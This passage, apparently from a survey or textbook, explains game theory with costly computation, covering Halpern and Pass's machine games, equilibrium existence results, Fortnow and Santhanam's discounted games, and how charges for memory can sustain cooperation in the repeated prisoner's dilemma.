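Information never hurts the player who receives it in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A player who learns more can still use that strategy with the same guarantee, even if the opponent knows about the new information and responds to it. Good's argument therefore still holds in these games.

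The guessing game becomes zero-sum if both players get 0 when their guesses match and a player who alone is right takes 3 from the other. If neither player can compute, both expect 0. If player 1 can compute and player 2 knows it, she copies him and both still get 0. In the original game, the players got a total of 6 when they disagreed and 4 when they agreed, so player 1's ability to compute reduced the total by making them agree.

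Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend a result by Marcin Pęski that applies Blackwell's ordering to these games. When the players' signals are independent given the facts, a change in information benefits a player in every zero-sum game only if that player's source is at least as good as before, in Blackwell's sense, and the opponent's is no better. A change that meets both conditions never hurts the player.

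Information is also harmless when the players' interests coincide closely enough. Bassan and colleagues consider games in which one combination of payoffs, achievable with full use of the available information, is best for every player. They prove that the players can reach this combination in equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. Single-person decisions always meet this condition, so Blackwell's comparison is a special case.

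For example, in a version of the guessing game, each player gets 6 if both are right and nothing otherwise. Knowing the answer lets them both get 6 every time. There is also a bad equilibrium in which both always give the wrong answer, since neither can gain by correcting it alone, so the result guarantees only that the good equilibrium exists. The original guessing game fails the condition because player 1's best outcome gives player 2 nothing. Bassan and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if a set of possible payoffs has no single point that is best for everyone, more information does harm in some game with those payoffs.

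### From information to computation

Gossner's *Ability and knowledge* (2010) gives a reason to expect these results to apply to computation. A player with more information has more strategies to choose from. When player 1 can't compute, he can only say "prime" or say "composite". When he can, he has two more strategies, always telling the truth and always lying. Gossner proves that the reverse also holds, so we can describe any gain in strategies as a gain in information. For instance, we can treat raising a player's cap on computation as giving the player a signal.

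The usual formula for the value of information doesn't work when computation is costly, as the example of the safe showed. Halpern and Pass propose a corrected version, the "value of computational information", and a "value of conversation" for an agent that can question an informed observer before deciding. Both measure what a single decision maker should pay, so neither includes opponents' responses.

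Other people can also often observe an ability to compute more easily than its result. Player 2 needs evidence that player 1 looked at a card to know that he has seen it, but she can know that he is able to recognize a prime just from knowing what machine and program he has. She can also learn this from his record, since a player who guesses at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Player 1 therefore tends to reveal a secret ability by using it.

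The ability to compute something can lower players' payoffs even if the player who has it never announces a result. Suppose two people hold tickets on the millionth digit of π, one paying 100 if it is even and the other paying 100 if it is odd. If neither can compute the digit, they agree to split the winnings, as the farmers did with their harvest. If one can compute it and the other knows this, the first would agree to split only when holding the losing ticket, so the second should refuse. Each then has an expected utility of 5 instead of the 7.07 they would get by splitting. They can avoid this loss only by agreeing before the computation is possible.

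Players also find it hard to prove that they have not used an ability. Player 1 can show player 2 that he hasn't looked at a card by leaving it face down in front of her, but he can't so easily show her that he hasn't run a program. If running the program is free, she should assume that he has run it.

Suppose that computing the answer reduces player 1's payoff by k, and that player 2 can't see whether he has done it. Computing could raise his payoff from 3 to 6 at most, before subtracting k. If k is above 3, she can therefore assume that he hasn't computed the answer and safely contradict him, and he keeps his 3. If k is below 3, there is an equilibrium in which he computes a third of the time and guesses at random otherwise, while she copies him with probability 1 − k/3. His expected payoff, after subtracting k whenever he computes, is then 2 + k/3. A larger k therefore makes him better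 off: he gets 2 if computing is free and 2.5 if k is 1.5.

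## Machine games: players choose programs and pay to run them

In the last version of the guessing game, player 1 chose whether to run a program that cost him k. Halpern and Pass's machine game is a general model of such choices. Each player chooses a program, the programs determine the actions, and payoffs depend on both the actions and the resources the programs use.

### The parts of a machine game

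Halpern and Pass start from the Bayesian game, the standard model of players with private information. Chance, which game theorists call nature, gives each player a type, which is what that player privately knows. A strategy specifies an action, or a lottery over actions, for each type the player might have, and in this model working out the action takes no effort.

A machine game replaces strategies with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It consists of:

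- the players, numbered 1 to m
- a set of machines that they may choose from
- the possible combinations of types, including one for nature, which can represent facts that no player knows
- a prior, which gives the probability of each combination of types
- a complexity function for each player, which assigns a whole number to a machine running on a given input
- a utility function for each player, which depends on everyone's types, everyone's actions and everyone's complexities.

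The complexity can stand for running time, memory, program length or a mixture of these. Each player's utility can depend on every player's complexity, so a player may care about finishing before a rival.

A machine receives its player's type and random coin tosses. Halpern and Pass count only the parts that the machine reads, which lets them charge for reading.

For example, suppose a player is asked whether a number is prime, and the number is equally likely to be 91, 93, 95 or 97. The payoffs are those of the primality bet (2 for a right answer, a loss of 1,000 for a wrong one and 1 for declining), and each division reduces the player's utility by 0.1. The player chooses a program that divides the number by 3, 5, 7 and 9 in turn. It answers "composite" as soon as one of them divides exactly, and "prime" if none does. Given 91, the program stops at 7, its third division. Its complexity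 is therefore 3, and the player's utility is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. The program needs one division for 93, two for 95 and four for 97. The average over the four numbers is 2.5 divisions, so the expected utility is 1.75.

A rival could run a program that tries the same divisors in the opposite order. It would need only two divisions for 91, so it would win any prize for speed on that number, but it would lose on 93.

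In general, player i's expected utility is:

Uᵢ(M₁, …, Mₘ) = E[uᵢ(t, a₁, …, aₘ, c₁, …, cₘ)]

Here t is the combination of types, aⱼ is the output of player j's machine Mⱼ, and cⱼ is the complexity of that machine on the input it received. The average E is over types and coin tosses. The machines form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every machine M′ᵢ that the player could have chosen instead,

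Uᵢ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(M′ᵢ, M₋ᵢ)

where M₋ᵢ stands for the other players' machines. In an ε-equilibrium, nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. Halpern and Pass point out that we can turn an ε-equilibrium into an exact one by charging players slightly more than ε to switch programs.

If there is only one player, adding a program to the set can't lower the best expected utility available, because the player can leave the program unused. This doesn't hold when there are opponents. In the guessing game, adding a program that computes the answer can leave player 1 worse off, because player 2 responds to the possibility that player 1 is running it.

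### Ex ante and type-by-type best responses

Halpern and Pass turn the primality bet into a machine game with one player. The player's type is one of the 2^99 odd numbers between 2^100 and 2^101, all equally likely. The payoffs are the same as before. A program is free if it runs for less than two units of time and costs 2 otherwise. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, and testing whether a number of this size is prime takes more than two.

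About one in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime, so the main options have these values:

| Program | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decline | 1 |
| Test the number and answer correctly | 0 |
| Always answer "composite" | about −27 |
| Always answer "prime" | about −971 |

Declining is best ex ante. The test has a gross value of 1 relative to declining and costs 2, so its net value is −1.

For any given number, either the program that prints "prime" or the program that prints "composite" gives the right answer in one unit of time and earns 2. So for every number, some program does better than declining, even though declining is the best program overall.

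This can't happen in an ordinary Bayesian game. A player who has a better action for some type can switch to it for that type and leave the rest of the strategy unchanged, at no cost. In the machine game, a program that combines all the best answers must compute which one to print, and that computation costs 2.

The best program for a particular number is also of little use to a player who can't identify it. Halpern and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this. We can assume that the player chooses a program before seeing the number, or we can add their "impossible" states and let the player assign a probability to the number being prime. A player who sees the number and still thinks it has a one in 35 chance of being prime expects to lose about 27 by printing "composite", and so declines to print it. Schwarz's argument against costly calculation relies on a similar assumption about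 knowledge, because its agent already knows what the calculation will recommend.

Halpern and Pass (2010) argue in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* that whether the player should choose a program before or after seeing the input depends on the application. For example, someone writing software to test whatever numbers customers enter has to choose beforehand.

*Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* explains that in games with several moves, a player may rationally choose to forget something when using memory lowers their payoff. The plan that was best before the game started may then no longer look best to a player who reconsiders partway through.

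### Strict preferences for randomising

In an ordinary game, a player never strictly prefers to randomise. In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, each driver does equally well by swerving, going straight or tossing a coin, and so has no reason to toss it. This is a common criticism of mixed equilibria.

Halpern and Pass argue that a machine game can give players a reason to randomise. Suppose a player loses 2 if their program runs past some time limit, and nothing otherwise. Randomised tests for primality are much faster in practice than deterministic ones, so there may be a limit that only a randomised test can meet. If that test is wrong once in a million times, a player who uses it earns about 1.999 on average. A player earns 0 with the slower deterministic test and 1 by declining to answer.

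However, a programmer could toss the coins once, write the results into the program, and use them for every number. Averaged over all possible results, these deterministic programs earn exactly as much as the randomised one, so at least one of them earns as much or more. The player therefore strictly prefers the randomised program only if the longer deterministic programs cost more or are not in the set of allowed machines. The definition of a machine game permits either assumption.

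Charging for the coin tosses themselves has a different effect, and can leave a game such as rock-paper-scissors with no equilibrium at all.

### The revelation principle

Halpern and Pass extend the model to players who exchange messages, so it can cover games with several moves. One example is the factoring game in Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai's *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*. One player sends a large number and the other tries to factor it. The second player always wins if computation is free, but the first seems to have the advantage if it isn't.

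Players may also send messages to a trusted mediator, who replies with advice. The revelation principle states that, for any equilibrium of a game with a mediator, some other mediator could achieve the same result by asking the players to report their types in full, and that telling the truth and following the advice would then be an equilibrium. This works because the new mediator can do for the players whatever they would have done with their information. People who design auctions and voting rules therefore need to consider only rules under which everyone tells the truth.

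The principle fails when making a full report lowers a player's payoff. Suppose two players each receive an n-digit binary number. The numbers are either identical or match in at most k places, where k is much smaller than n. A player earns 1 if they send fewer than k + 2 digits and then correctly say whether the numbers are identical, and 0 otherwise.

Let n be 1,000 and k be 9. Each player can send their first 10 digits to a mediator, who tells the players whether the digits agree. Two different numbers match in at most 9 places, so they must differ in at least one of the first 10, and the players always get the right answer. This is an equilibrium. No mediator can make full reporting an equilibrium, because a player who reports all 1,000 digits earns nothing whatever the mediator does, and would do better to send nothing and guess.

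The cost in this example is for communication rather than thought, but it undermines the principle in the same way. The mediator can reason for the players only after receiving their information, which is too costly for them to send. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) had already made a similar point without this formal model.

Costly computation can also make honesty possible where ordinary game theory rules it out. In their talk slides *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Pass and Halpern give the example of Alice and Bob, who want to find out whether they love each other. Each privately answers yes or no, and a trusted party announces only whether both said yes. Each also slightly prefers to mislead the other. If Alice doesn't love Bob, she already knows the true result is no, so she loses nothing by answering yes and misleading him.

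The remedy in the slides is a procedure in which answering yes requires solving a hard puzzle, but nobody else can tell which answer a person is giving. If the effort outweighs what Alice would gain by misleading Bob, she answers no when she doesn't love him. If the effort matters less to her than her privacy, she is still willing to answer yes when she does.

### The value of computational information

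In the example of the safe, half of the combination was valuable although it told the player nothing about the secret inside. In a machine game, we can calculate what such a hint is worth. Let q be the information that the player might receive, and let u(M) be the utility from running program M, including its cost. Halpern and Pass define:

value of computational information = E[max over M of E(u(M) | q)] − max over M of E(u(M))

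The first term is the average payoff if the player learns q and then picks the best program. The second is the payoff from the best program without q. Strictly, both terms use the least upper bound instead of the maximum, since an infinite set of programs may have no best member. The formula has the same form as Good's comparison, with programs in place of acts. The value is again never negative, because the player could run the same program as before.

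In the safe example, suppose the player has time to try 2^20 combinations, about a million. There are 2^40 combinations, so the chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If the player learns the first 20 digits, only 2^20 combinations remain and the player is certain to get the $1,000,000, so the hint is worth almost the full million.

The hint has a different value if the player pays 10 cents for each attempt instead of facing a deadline. Without the hint, the player won't try, because each attempt has about a one in a trillion chance of success. With it, the player needs about 524,000 attempts on average, which cost about $52,400, so the hint is worth about $947,600. A 21st digit would be worth another $26,200 because it would halve the search again, whereas it would be worth nothing under the deadline.

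The formula also gives the value of learning that an algorithm is reliable. Suppose that a right answer about primality pays 10, a wrong one costs 10 and passing pays 1. Only about one in 27 numbers below 2^40 is prime, so if the number is chosen at random from that range, a player who always says "composite" averages about 9.25, and a perfect, free algorithm adds at most 0.75. If primes and composites are equally likely, the player's best option without the algorithm is to pass, and the same algorithm adds 9.

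Halpern and Pass treat conversation separately because taking part in one may require computation. Suppose a player wins 100 for guessing a number from 1 to 100. A blind guess is worth 1 on average, but seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find the number, so a conversation that allows them is worth 99. Suppose instead that the informant reveals the number only if the player factors the product of two large primes. The conversation is still worth 99 if computation is free, but it may be worth almost nothing if factoring is expensive.

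### Why an agent may ignore later evidence

Psychologists have found that people put too much weight on evidence they hear early, and that many ignore new evidence once they are confident enough. Halpern and Pass explain this as the behaviour of an agent that loses a small amount of utility for each piece of evidence it takes in.

Suppose a juror has to decide whether a defendant is guilty, and initially thinks the chance is even. Each piece of evidence independently points to the truth with probability 0.75. A correct verdict is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each piece of evidence costs 0.02 to absorb. The best policy is to continue until the evidence on one side outnumbers the evidence on the other by a certain margin:

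| Margin at which the juror stops | Chance of a correct verdict | Average pieces of evidence | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 0.836 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 5.6 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 7.8 | 0.832 |

The juror should stop once one side leads by three pieces of evidence. If the first three pieces all point to guilt, the juror reaches a verdict and ignores the rest, even if a hundred more are available. Examining more evidence would make the verdict more accurate, but the net value of doing so would be negative.

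Two such jurors can reach opposite conclusions when they are presented with the same evidence. Suppose one initially leans towards innocence and the other towards guilt, each as strongly as if they had already heard one piece of evidence. The first two pieces point to innocence and the next four to guilt. The juror who leaned towards innocence reaches a margin of three after two pieces and stops listening. The other listens to all six and concludes that the defendant is guilty.

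Both jurors correctly weigh everything they hear, so the model accounts for people who stop paying attention, but not for people who take in later evidence and give it too little weight. It also shows that ignoring freely available evidence can be rational, because absorbing it may take effort.

### What the model leaves uncharged

In the example with four numbers, the program that tests divisors has an expected utility of 1.75. Another program could answer "prime" if the number is 97 and "composite" otherwise. It makes no divisions and always earns 2. Writing it requires finding out which of the four numbers is prime, but that work doesn't reduce the player's utility, because Halpern and Pass assume that players already know which program is best.

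Halpern and Pass partly address this by letting the modeller include a program's length, or the difficulty of finding it, in the complexity function. Their model also lets players be unsure how long a program will take. A player might, for example, assign a probability of 2/3 to its finishing before a deadline. But they concede that working out such a probability may itself take substantial computation.

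One proposal is to let the programs compute probabilities and utilities as well as actions, and to count all of this computation as a cost. It would then be unclear what counts as the best choice for a player who has not yet worked out any probabilities. Another proposal is to give each player a few familiar programs, one of which "thinks" by producing new programs or better estimates of the old ones. A chess player looking for promising lines of play does something similar. The player could return to thinking at any time but would have to decide when to stop, and this decision brings back the regress that affects a single agent.

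### Whether a cost function can explain anything

A modeller who can choose any costs can make almost any behaviour an equilibrium. In chicken, suppose we charge each driver 5 for running any program except the one that always swerves. Going straight now yields −1 if the other driver swerves and −5 otherwise, while swerving yields 3 and 1 respectively. Both drivers therefore swerve, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the same method works for any strategies a computer can carry out.

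One of their replies is that people keep using strategies they know are not the best, because switching takes effort. They cite William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser's study of health plans at Harvard. Older professors who already had a plan joined a new one much less often than new professors did. Comparing plans takes work, and someone fairly happy with their current plan has less reason to do it.

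This is evidence that such costs exist, but not that they have the size a particular model requires. If a modeller infers the cost from the behaviour and then uses it to explain the same behaviour, the explanation is circular. Halpern and Pass suggest measuring costs by experiment. For example, researchers could give players of a repeated game a counter showing how many rounds remain, and see whether they play differently when they no longer have to keep track.

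Their other reply is that a few simple costs explain much of behaviour. They use a cost for memory to explain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a cost for computation to explain why tennis players serve in predictable patterns. This is more persuasive than assuming a separate cost for each case, though they claim to explain only the general pattern of behaviour, not its exact size.

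The objection has less force against results that hold for many cost functions at once. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) define a communication protocol as secure if players are willing to run it without a trusted mediator whenever they would be willing to give their information to one. Because this must hold in every machine game, nobody can make a protocol look secure by picking convenient costs.

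The same draft proposes testing whether an individual equilibrium remains an equilibrium when the players get faster computers. In the original primality bet, a player who declines because the computation costs $1.50 would compute the answer on a machine twice as fast, where it costs 75 cents. Declining remains an equilibrium after the upgrade only if the computation cost at least $2 on the old machine.

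## When games with costly computation have no equilibrium

Some machine games have no Nash equilibrium, however fast the computers are. John Nash proved that every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, but the players may have to randomise. If randomising takes costly computation, they may prefer not to randomise.

### Charging for randomness in rock-paper-scissors

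In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both players get 0 for a draw. The ordinary game has only one equilibrium, in which each player chooses each action a third of the time. Halpern and Pass turn it into a machine game in which a player's payoff falls by 1 for using a program that always plays the same action and by 2 for using one that randomises.

Suppose both players randomise equally over the three actions. Each averages 0 from the game, or −2 after paying for the program. A player who switches to always playing rock still averages 0 but pays only 1, so the ordinary equilibrium fails. We can rule out every other pair of programs in three steps:

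1. No randomising program is a best response. What it wins on average is a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors would each win. At least one of the three wins that much or more, and a program that always plays it costs 1 less.
2. In any equilibrium, both programs must therefore be deterministic.
3. Two deterministic programs can't be an equilibrium, because at least one player isn't winning. That player can switch to the action that beats the other's, at no extra cost.

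The argument works for any extra cost of randomising, however small, but a smaller cost can reduce what a player gains by switching. If randomising costs 0.01 more, a player who switches from equal randomising to a fixed move gains 0.01, so the ordinary equilibrium is still an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. With costs of 1 and 2, some player can always gain at least 1, which is as much as turning a draw into a win.

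Halpern and Pass suggest that the cost of randomising explains how champions play in real rock-paper-scissors tournaments, since champions clearly don't choose the three moves with equal probability. Their play is weak evidence of such a cost, because a player who randomises equally can't beat anyone on average. A champion would therefore look for patterns in opponents' play even if randomising had no cost.

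In a second version, the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and later steps reduce a player's payoff. Players randomise by tossing fair coins. There is still no equilibrium, because a program with limited time can't choose rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly 1/3 each. In 10,000 steps it can toss at most 10,000 coins, which gives 2^10,000 equally likely sequences. If m of them lead to rock, the probability of rock is m/2^10,000, which can't equal 1/3 because no power of 2 is divisible by 3.

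If a program's probabilities are not exactly equal, some fixed action beats it on average. So if both programs stop within the free steps, each player has a fixed action that would average more than 0. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both already average more than 0, and at least one would do better by switching. A program that sometimes runs past the free steps isn't a best response either, because some fixed action wins at least as much on average and costs nothing.

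However, players can come extremely close to playing each move a third of the time. A program can toss a coin twice and play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails it tries again, and if it still has no result after 10,000 tosses, it plays rock. If only the tosses count as steps, an opponent can gain no more than 2^−10,000 on average by exploiting the error. An approximate equilibrium is a good guide to how to play here, but a poor one when randomising lowers a player's payoff by 1 compared with not randomising.

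### Two conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if either all computation or all randomising is free. Both theorems assume that the game has finitely many types and actions and is computable, meaning that a program can calculate every probability and payoff as precisely as required.

If all computation is free, the machine game has the same payoffs as an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. We still have to show that programs can play an equilibrium, since the probabilities might be numbers that no program can calculate. The conditions for an equilibrium form a finite list of polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients, and a theorem associated with the logician Alfred Tarski implies that any such list with a solution in the real numbers also has one in the computable numbers.

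A program can use coin tosses as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. It assigns each action a range of numbers and stops tossing once it can tell which range the number is in. In rock-paper-scissors, the ranges meet at 1/3 and 2/3. The program needs three tosses on average, but no fixed number is always enough, so the method gives each action a probability of exactly 1/3 only if the extra tosses are free.

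The second theorem allows programs to be costly. Each player has a finite set of deterministic programs, can randomise among them for free, and pays only for the one they run. If we treat each program as an action and include its cost in the payoffs, we again have an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem applies, and a program can randomise in the same way as before.

For example, suppose that the program for scissors costs 0.25 and the programs for rock and paper are free. The game still has an equilibrium, but instead of choosing each move with probability 1/3, each player chooses rock with probability 1/4, paper with probability 5/12 and scissors with probability 1/3. Each loses 1/12 on average.

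Halpern and Pass defend the assumption that randomising is free with an idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Each player might use one deterministic program, and the probabilities would describe the opponents' beliefs about which one it is. No player would then toss a coin, so randomising would not reduce anyone's payoff.

### Players who can always compute a little more

A game can also lack an equilibrium because each player can always gain by computing more than the other. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, study sequences of games, numbered n = 1, 2, 3, ..., in which each player chooses one program to play every game. In a "polynomial game", the lengths of the actions and types, and the time needed to calculate payoffs, grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Each player may choose any program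 that runs for at most n^r steps, for some fixed r, and running time does not reduce payoffs.

The programs are in equilibrium if no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another program. An amount is negligible if, for every k, it eventually falls below 1/n^k as n grows. Without this allowance, even a lone codebreaker might have no best program, because one more guess at the key would always help slightly.

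In the main example, two players receive the same list of puzzles, and each tries to solve more than the other. Each puzzle gives the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the player has to find an input that produces it. The length of the list depends on a number n. If n is 1,024, there are ten puzzles, with inputs of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 binary digits. Trying every input takes about n attempts for the first puzzle, n² for the second and n³ for the third. A player who spends long enough to solve three puzzles this way loses to one who solves four, who loses to one who solves five. The list gets longer as n grows, so there is always another puzzle to solve.

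A player might have a cleverer method than trying every input, so Halpern and colleagues assume that some one-way functions resist even very long attacks. Nobody has proved this, though similar assumptions are standard in cryptography. The researchers show that, for large n, a program that runs for n^r steps almost never solves more than 60r puzzles, but a rival can solve 60r + 1 by trying every input, in roughly n^(60r+2) steps. They also prove that for every ε, however large, some polynomial game has no ε-equilibrium.

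If we remove the limit on running time, the puzzle game has an equilibrium in which both players solve every puzzle. The game also has an equilibrium if the players have only one puzzle, with an input n digits long. No permitted program has more than a negligible chance of solving it, so both players can guess.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that limiting the size of the programs may also produce an equilibrium in some games, but they show that having finitely many programs isn't enough to guarantee one. In another example, each program can run for at most T steps. Alice and Bob each print a 0 or a 1. Alice wins if the digits match; otherwise Bob wins. Each program then uses its remaining steps to print as many characters as it can, and whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1.

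A program with a fixed digit prints it in one step, leaving T − 1 steps, while tossing a coin takes at least one step more. A player who randomises can switch to a fixed digit that does at least as well in the first part and leaves time to print more characters in the second. If neither player randomises, whoever loses the first part would do better to change digits, so the game has no equilibrium. In an ordinary game, a mixture of best responses is also a best response, but here the mixture is slower than the programs it mixes. A cap on computation therefore has the same effect as a payoff penalty for randomising.

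Halpern and colleagues compare the puzzle game to an arms race, citing Bitcoin miners, who earn money by solving puzzles and have used increasingly sophisticated machines. But miners pay for machines and electricity, while players in the puzzle game compute for free. If each further step reduced the players' payoffs, the race might end.

### Discounting payoffs by computing time

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, propose a model in which a payoff loses a fixed fraction δ of its value with each step of computation. A payoff of u after t steps is worth:

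u(1 − δ)^t

If δ is one in a million, a prize of 100 is worth 99.9 after a thousand steps, about 37 after a million, and less than 0.005 after ten million. Each player has their own δ, which is smaller for a player with a faster computer. A player who takes slightly longer loses only slightly more, unlike a player who misses a fixed deadline.

In the largest-integer game, two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins 100. If the numbers are equal, each player gets 50. The ordinary game has no equilibrium, not even an approximate one, because a player can always name a larger number. In the discounted game, larger numbers take longer to write, and the prize loses a fraction δ of its value with each step. Suppose δ is one in a million and both players write a number ten million digits long. Each gets almost nothing, but writing a larger number would also take at least ten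 million steps, by which time the prize would be worth less than 0.005. Neither player can therefore gain much by switching, although each would get nearly 50 if both wrote a single 9.

Fortnow and Santhanam focus on what happens as computers get faster and δ approaches zero. They call a pair of programs a "uniform equilibrium" if neither player can gain in this limit by switching to another fixed program. In every uniform equilibrium of the largest-integer game, both players' payoffs approach zero.

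Fortnow and Santhanam's "Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time" proves that a uniform equilibrium exists in every discounted game with bounded, computable payoffs, even if the players have infinitely many actions, provided that these can be listed. Payoffs shrink with each step of computation, so after enough steps any bounded payoff is worth almost nothing. We can therefore ignore what a program would do after that point and consider only finitely many programs. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium among these, which is an approximate equilibrium of the full game. Finding this equilibrium also takes time, so the players instead solve an easier version of the game with a larger discount rate δ, chosen so that the calculation hardly reduces their payoffs.

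If the payoffs are unbounded, there may be no approximate equilibrium. For example, if naming the number i gives a payoff of 2^i, writing one more digit increases the payoff by far more than the delay reduces it.

This theorem is consistent with the result about rock-paper-scissors. If we add 2 to every payoff to keep them positive, and δ is one in a million, a player who tosses a few coins loses a few millionths of a point. The player could still gain that amount by switching to a fixed action, but this doesn't rule out a uniform equilibrium because the gain disappears as δ approaches zero.

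Fortnow and Santhanam also use their model to analyse Ben-Sasson and colleagues' factoring game, in which Alice sends a number and Bob tries to factor it. Before discounting, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Alice's discount rate is δ and Bob's is δ^c, where c is greater than 1. If δ is 1/1,000 and c is 2, Bob can compute about a thousand times longer than Alice before losing the same share of his payoff.

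If a polynomial-time program can factor nearly all of the numbers that Alice could generate quickly, and c is large enough, Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium. If Alice can quickly generate numbers that are hard to factor, there is a uniform equilibrium in which she wins, whatever the value of c. She sends a random number that is just short enough to write without losing much of her payoff, and Bob stops immediately and takes a payoff of 1 because the extra point for factoring the number isn't worth the time it would take.

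This result depends on comparing Bob's program only with other fixed programs. If he could choose a new program for each value of δ, he could include a table of the factors of every number Alice might send and look up the answer. The table would be impossibly large when δ is small, but the model penalizes only running time.

Even when factoring is hard, Bob wins in another uniform equilibrium. His program tries to factor any number by brute force, however long that takes, so Alice can't beat him and sends the number 2. Fortnow and Santhanam expect her to choose the equilibrium she prefers, because she moves first. If she did send a long number, Bob would be better off stopping than running his program.

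### Reconsidering a program partway through

Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best way to continue from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, given what the player believes there. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* extends the idea to machine games by treating each step of a program as a move. The program's internal state determines what the player knows and remembers. A player who reconsiders at some state replaces the rest of the program with a different one.

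In one example, a single player receives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and chooses between two programs. If the input is 1, both programs write "11", for a payoff of 4. If the input is 0, the smaller program writes nothing, for a payoff of 2, and the larger one writes "00", for a payoff of 3. The larger program has an extra state, which reduces its payoff by 0.75 for either input, while the smaller program has no deduction.

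| Program | Payoff if the input is 0 | Payoff if the input is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Larger | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The smaller program is better ex ante. But a player who has chosen it and then sees a 0 would gain 0.25 by switching to the larger one. A player who always switches at that point is in effect using the larger program, and averages 2.75 instead of 3. The extra state also lowers the payoff by 0.75 when the input is 1, but a player who has seen a 0 no longer counts this loss.

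Halpern and Pass therefore define two kinds of sequential equilibrium. In the interim kind, a player can switch to any available program at any state. In the ex ante kind, each player commits to a program at the start, and a change at a given state counts only if it leaves the program's cost the same on every run that doesn't reach that state. The smaller program passes the ex ante test but fails the interim one. Since it is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the game has no interim equilibrium.

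The usual definition of a machine game already assumes this kind of commitment, because each player chooses a program once and the program makes every later decision. The assumption is reasonable if the extra state represents hardware that a player can't acquire partway through a run. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if a program's cost on each run depends only on what happens in that run, as running time does.

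Neither kind of sequential equilibrium exists in a game without a Nash equilibrium. If a game has finitely many programs and a Nash equilibrium, it also has an ex ante sequential equilibrium with the same outcomes.

Even a sequential equilibrium can contain an empty threat if a program doesn't read its input. Suppose Alice can end a game, so that she and Bob get 1 each, or let Bob choose between 3 each and nothing for either. Bob would choose 3 each, so in the ordinary game the only sequential equilibrium is for Alice to let him choose. In the machine game, Bob can use a program that always chooses nothing for either, without reading Alice's move. Alice's best response is then to end the game. Bob's program has no state that records that she let him choose, so he never gets a chance to reconsider. If computation is free, this is a sequential equilibrium of both kinds, and each player gets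 1 instead of 3.

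## How limits on memory change repeated games

Making computation more costly can leave every player better off. Halpern and Pass show this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or −3 rather than −5). So both defect and get −3, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

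### Paying to count the rounds

Suppose the players know that they will play exactly 20 rounds. A payoff in round m is multiplied by δ^m, where δ is 0.9, so later rounds count for less. If using memory doesn't reduce a player's payoff, both players defect in round 20, because there is no later round in which to be punished. Cooperating in round 19 therefore can't improve a player's payoff in round 20, so both defect in round 19 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Defecting throughout is the only equilibrium outcome, and each player's total payoff is about −23.7.

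A player using the strategy "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players cooperate throughout and get about 23.7 each. With free memory this isn't an equilibrium, because a player can follow tit for tat for 19 rounds and defect in the last. Defecting earns 2 extra points, which are worth 2 × 0.9^20, or about 0.243, after discounting.

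To defect only in the last round, a player has to keep track of the round number. In Halpern and Pass's machine game, each program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory, but counting rounds does. Suppose that any program that uses memory loses 0.25 points. Against tit for tat, counting gains 0.243 points before this penalty and loses about 0.007 after it, so neither player counts. Neither player incurs the penalty, but it makes possible an equilibrium in which each gets 47 points more.

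A player could also defect without counting. Defecting in some earlier round k gains 2δ^k but loses at least 6δ^(k+1) in the next round, when the other player retaliates. A program without memory can't wait until round 20 to defect, because it can't distinguish round 20 from rounds 2 to 19. In each of them, the other player has just cooperated. Halpern and Pass prove that tit for tat is an equilibrium if memory costs at least 2δ^N, δ is between 0.5 and 1, and the number of rounds N is more than 2. Tit for tat remains an equilibrium if randomness or other computation is also costly, as long as programs as simple as tit for tat are free.

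When later payoffs are discounted, longer games need a smaller charge for memory to deter defection in the last round. A charge of about 0.00005 is enough with 100 rounds, but 0.25 is too small with 19, because defecting in the last round is then worth 0.27. If all rounds count equally, the last defection is always worth 2, and Halpern and Pass instead assume a charge for memory that grows without limit as the game gets longer.

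Charging players for memory makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Always defecting needs no memory, and it is still the best reply to itself. Halpern and Pass favour tit for tat as an account of real behaviour because people often cooperate in experiments and tit for tat has done very well in tournaments between computer programs.

### When only one player pays

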